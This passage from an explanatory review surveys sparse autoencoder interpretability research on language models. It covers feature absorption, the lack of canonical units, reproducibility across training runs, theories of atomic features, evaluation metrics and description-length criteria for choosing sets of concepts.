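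Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the training objective. Suppose a dog text adds the vector $d$ to the hidden state and a terrier text adds $d + t$. The nested code rebuilds $d + t$ with two active units, "dog" for $d$ and "terrier" for $t$. If the "terrier" unit has the direction $d + t$ instead, it can rebuild the same vector alone and "dog" can stay off, which makes the code sparser with an equally good reconstruction. A penalty on total strength also favours absorption. If $d$ and $t$ are perpendicular and have length 1, absorption cuts the total strength from 2 to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

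They confirmed this on artificial data with four on/off features. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four units recovered all of them. When one feature could be on only if another was on, the unit for the broader feature switched off whenever the narrower feature was on.

The same thing happens in real models. One unit in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B seems to detect tokens that start with "s", but it is off for the token "short". A unit for the word "short" is on instead, and its direction includes a component for starting with "s". Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" unit strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they took the "starts with s" component out of the unit's direction, removing the unit no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public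 ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

### Einstein in pieces

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests some researchers' hope that a large enough autoencoder would find the one correct set of units. It calls a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 units, and moved units from larger ones into smaller ones. If an added unit reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. An added unit usually reduced the error if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of its nearest neighbour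 in the smaller autoencoder was below about 0.7, and usually increased it otherwise.

By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest autoencoder were new compared with the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all the new units to the smallest autoencoder cut its error by almost 10%. The other units mostly represented information that the smallest autoencoder already captured. Some were narrower versions of a single old unit, while others resembled several, as if the larger autoencoder had combined them.

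A sparsity penalty favours units that combine concepts. An autoencoder with six units can describe three colours and three shapes by activating two units for each object. With nine units, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs to activate only one per object. The units in a larger autoencoder can therefore represent concepts that are less basic than those in a smaller one.

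To test whether an autoencoder's directions are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 units, to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a large one. The second autoencoder used four units per direction on average. The "Einstein" direction broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a direction's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder's units also closely resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 units.

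However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may be in the other 45%. The experiment shows that many units in large autoencoders are partly combinations, but not that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. It covered only one model, and the experiments on moving units covered two.

### The same data, another random seed

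A correct set should also reappear when someone repeats the training from a different random starting point, but the reported agreement varies widely. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of units between GPT-2 autoencoders of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found close matches for only 42% in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B.

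Much of the gap probably comes from differences in autoencoder design. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders penalised the total strength of unit activations, while most of Paulo and Belrose's kept a fixed number of units active (TopK). When Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2, the penalty gave more reproducible units. Agreement fell as the number of units grew, though we would expect it to rise if larger autoencoders were approaching the correct set. Even with nine training runs, about 35% of the units in a typical Pythia run had no match in any other. Many of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

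In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each unit reappeared. They called a unit stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The table compares this design with others of similar sparsity.

| Design | Active units | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
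|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The designs that rebuild hidden states most accurately tend to have fewer stable units. Longer training improved stability at first, but about 8% of the TopK design's units were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

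The unstable units were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing unstable units did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their lower activity.

Although these units differed from run to run, they spanned a similar space. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with an artificial example in 32 dimensions. They created 100 on/off features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions span the same plane. The autoencoder finds the plane but not the particular features that generated the data, even though these features are binary.

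This explanation is less certain for the unstable units in GPT-2. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy, was about 60% of the 768 available, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not show that every unstable unit has the same cause.

### A theory with one correct set

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a correct set of concepts may exist. They assume that every hidden state is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, each with its own strength. If the strengths vary richly enough and the directions are well separated, no other list can describe all the hidden states with fewer active directions at a time. A shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many active directions at a time.

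The theorem does not apply to on/off concepts. Suppose a hidden state is 0, $a$, $b$ or $a+b$, depending on which of two binary concepts are on. The directions $a$ and $b$ can describe all four states, but $a+b$ needs both of them. Adding $a+b$ as a third direction means every state needs at most one. This no longer holds if the strengths can vary, because a state such as $2a+b$ lies along none of the three directions. In this theory, the set is therefore unique because strengths vary, and binarisation discards those strengths.

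Peng and colleagues also prove that under suitable conditions, an autoencoder that is too small for the full list recovers the most common directions first. A larger autoencoder should then keep the units for those directions and add new ones. They tested this on two large text-embedding models. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units, about 70% of the units had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 units. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their units.

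Their most surprising prediction is that as an autoencoder grows, its unit for "dog" may be replaced by units for individual breeds, but should return once there is room for both levels. This happened in some cases. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest autoencoders. Leask and colleagues may therefore have seen an intermediate stage, though they used different models and autoencoders. The results support a large shared core of units, but 30% of the units in the small autoencoders lacked a match somewhere.

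### Concepts as sets of data points

Many of these studies compare directions, but a direction doesn't specify which texts a concept covers. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead define a concept as the set of data points to which it applies. "Terrier" is the set of hidden states from terrier texts. A unit also defines a set, namely the hidden states that activate it, and a group of units defines the set that activates all of them. To learn a concept is to match its set, and they distinguish three standards:

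- **Detection** requires the units to be on for every example of the concept. An "animal" unit detects terriers, because it is on for all of them.
- **Separation** also requires at least one of the units to be off for every other data point. "Animal" fails this for terriers, because it is also on for cats.
- **Approximation** compares the two sets across the whole space, including regions without data. If the data contain no wolves, a unit can separate terriers perfectly and still be on for wolves. Approximation counts that as an error.

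Absorption is then a detection failure, because the "dog" unit misses some dogs. Splitting replaces one set with several smaller ones that barely overlap and together cover about the same points.

Under this definition, a single ordinary ReLU unit can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide the concept's examples from everything else, because the unit is on at only one side of such a boundary. A group of units can enclose a concept from several sides. In a two-dimensional example, the best single unit had an F1 score of 0.405 on a concept surrounded by others, while seven units together reached 0.887. But the enclosed region never has dents or holes, so if the terriers lie in the middle of the other dogs, no group of these units can separate "dog but not terrier".

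Zhang and colleagues tested whether units preserve implications in 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They used prefixes as concepts, which are strictly nested because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each prefix, they took the units that were on for at least 70% of its examples and chose the one that was on for the fewest tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% had units that were nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes had the same unit, and in 29% the units weren't nested at all.

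The units often stood for something slightly different from the human concept. The unit for "b" was also on for "getBean" and "listBox", so it was closer to "b near the start". The prefix "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t". Nearly all the units that took over tokens from a letter's unit were also on for many tokens outside that letter, so they were overlapping concepts rather than true children, which complicates the usual account of absorption. The figures depend on choosing a single unit for each prefix, and spelling may be a poor guide to how models organise meaning. A search that started from the units instead found sensible hierarchies, such as Reuters and CNN under news media, but most units had only a very broad unit above them.

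### One concept for each unit

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an ideal set of atomic interpretable units, the basic terms used to explain the model. Units and concepts should correspond one to one. The set should cover every concept and contain no unused units, and only a few units should be active for any text.

These requirements depend on the level of detail. Some concepts are missing or share a unit if there are too few units, and some units are unused or duplicate others if there are too many. A unit is "atomic" if the explanation doesn't divide it further, so "dog" can be atomic in one explanation and not in another. You can use the framework to test whether a set of units suits a chosen level of detail, but not to choose the level.

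Its measure of hidden multiple meanings, called DAME, takes into account that a few units supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active units supplied 7.8% of the total activation for a text. An average over thousands of units can hide problems in these few, so DAME divides the units into quarters by their average share of the activation and tests each quarter separately. As in Quirke and colleagues' tests, a language model describes each unit. Another model then uses the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the unit. Guessing would get the order right one time in six.

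Zhang and Wang applied this to more than 600 autoencoders. The order was right 61.8% of the time for units in the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of autoencoders and remained when they compared units that were active equally often. A low score can also mean that a unit has one meaning that is hard to put into words. A binary unit has no medium strength, so the test would need to be changed for binary autoencoders.

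To measure redundancy, Zhang and Wang count pairs of units whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, units in the top quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active unit. Some of these pairs divide one concept by context, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one unit responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the hidden state raised the score of the same word, "aim".

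Sharding can be hard to tell from absorption. In the absorbed code for dogs, "dog" has the direction $d$ and "terrier" has $d+t$. If $d$ and $t$ are perpendicular and equally long, the two units' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.707, just above the threshold, and the units are never on together. The redundancy measure would therefore count a real distinction between terriers and other dogs as duplication.

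### Let the task decide

Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Someone checking whether a model detects harmful requests may need one broad concept, while someone studying what it has learned about chemistry may need a concept for each element. In Leask and colleagues' tests, the best size for detecting known concepts varied between datasets.

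With this approach, researchers can no longer expect to agree on a single catalogue of concepts. Two teams with different autoencoders may report different concepts in the same model, and neither list is complete. A researcher who tries many autoencoder sizes and reports the best result can also mistake chance for a real finding, as can happen when choosing which layer to probe.

Finer division also tends to make units less reliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a unit, then checked whether the unit responded to them. On average, units in wider autoencoders responded to a smaller share of the new texts. In an autoencoder with about a million units, 82 of the 1,347 units with very clear meanings responded to at most half of their new texts. Human judges rated 79% of a sample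 of missed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the unit.

### Keep "animal", "dog" and "terrier"

Another option is to keep both broad and detailed concepts in one set. Shi and colleagues mention autoencoders trained to rebuild the hidden state from sets of units of several sizes. If the first 1,000 units must rebuild it reasonably well alone, they have to include broad concepts, and later units can add detail. A related design trains TopK at several sparsity levels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, it had many more stable units than ordinary TopK but explained slightly less of the variance.

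A set with several levels can be used to answer both broad and narrow questions, but its bits are no longer independent and more of them are on at once. Anyone who edits a concept also has to decide what happens to the concepts above and below it. Researchers still have to choose the levels, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's concepts may overlap too much to fit a tree.

In a thought experiment from an online discussion among interpretability researchers, a model stores a thousand animals as different mixtures of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, while others use size for any animal. The hidden state can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes. Adding both sums would count everything twice, so an autoencoder, which has to rebuild the hidden state, cannot give both kinds of concept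 their full strengths. A list of probes can include both, because probes only read the hidden state.

### Count the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the set that gives the shortest description of the data at a fixed level of accuracy. They imagine sending hidden states to someone who already has the list of directions. Naming one of $D$ units takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes another $B$ bits. With $L$ active units, the message needs at most about

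$$L\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active units out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the hidden state at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, giving every possible text of 128 tokens its own unit takes about 2,006 bits by the same formula. (The paper's figure of 13,993 seems to come from multiplying by 7 instead of adding it.) The useful autoencoder lies between the extremes, though it loses some detail that the other two keep. For on/off units $B$ is zero, so the cost is only that of naming the active units.

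Unlike sparsity, this rule does not always favour combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of texts, independently of each other. By the binary entropy formula, separate units take 0.469 bits each, or 0.938 in total. Units for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square" take 0.954 bits, although they are slightly sparser. But if 9% of texts are about blue squares, 1% about other blue things and 1% about other squares, the three units need only 0.598 bits, while the two separate units still need 0.938, so the rule favours including a unit for "blue square".

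We can apply the same count to dogs. Suppose 10% of texts are about dogs, and one in ten of these is about a terrier.

| Code | Bits per text | Average active units |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "terrier", recorded separately | 0.550 | 0.11 |
| "Terrier" and "other dog" | 0.517 | 0.10 |
| "Dog", then "terrier" only if "dog" is on | 0.516 | 0.11 |

If the code treats the bits as unrelated, it encodes the same information twice, and absorption looks better. If it uses the implication, the nested concepts need fewer bits, but only about 1,400 fewer in a million texts. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest autoencoders with this kind of tree structure for the same reason.

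They tested the rule on images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had units for pen strokes. Sparser ones had units that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had units for small fragments. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of image models, blocks of two to four dimensions each gave the shortest description, so the shortest description need not consist of yes-or-no concepts.

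Minimizing the number of bits also doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts, since encoding royalty and the XOR from the previous section takes no more bits than encoding royalty and gender. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that people can understand each unit, or each tree of units, separately. The best division also depends on the texts and the permitted error. A concept that appears once in a million texts barely affects the total number of bits, so the rule may leave it out even if a safety researcher is looking for it.
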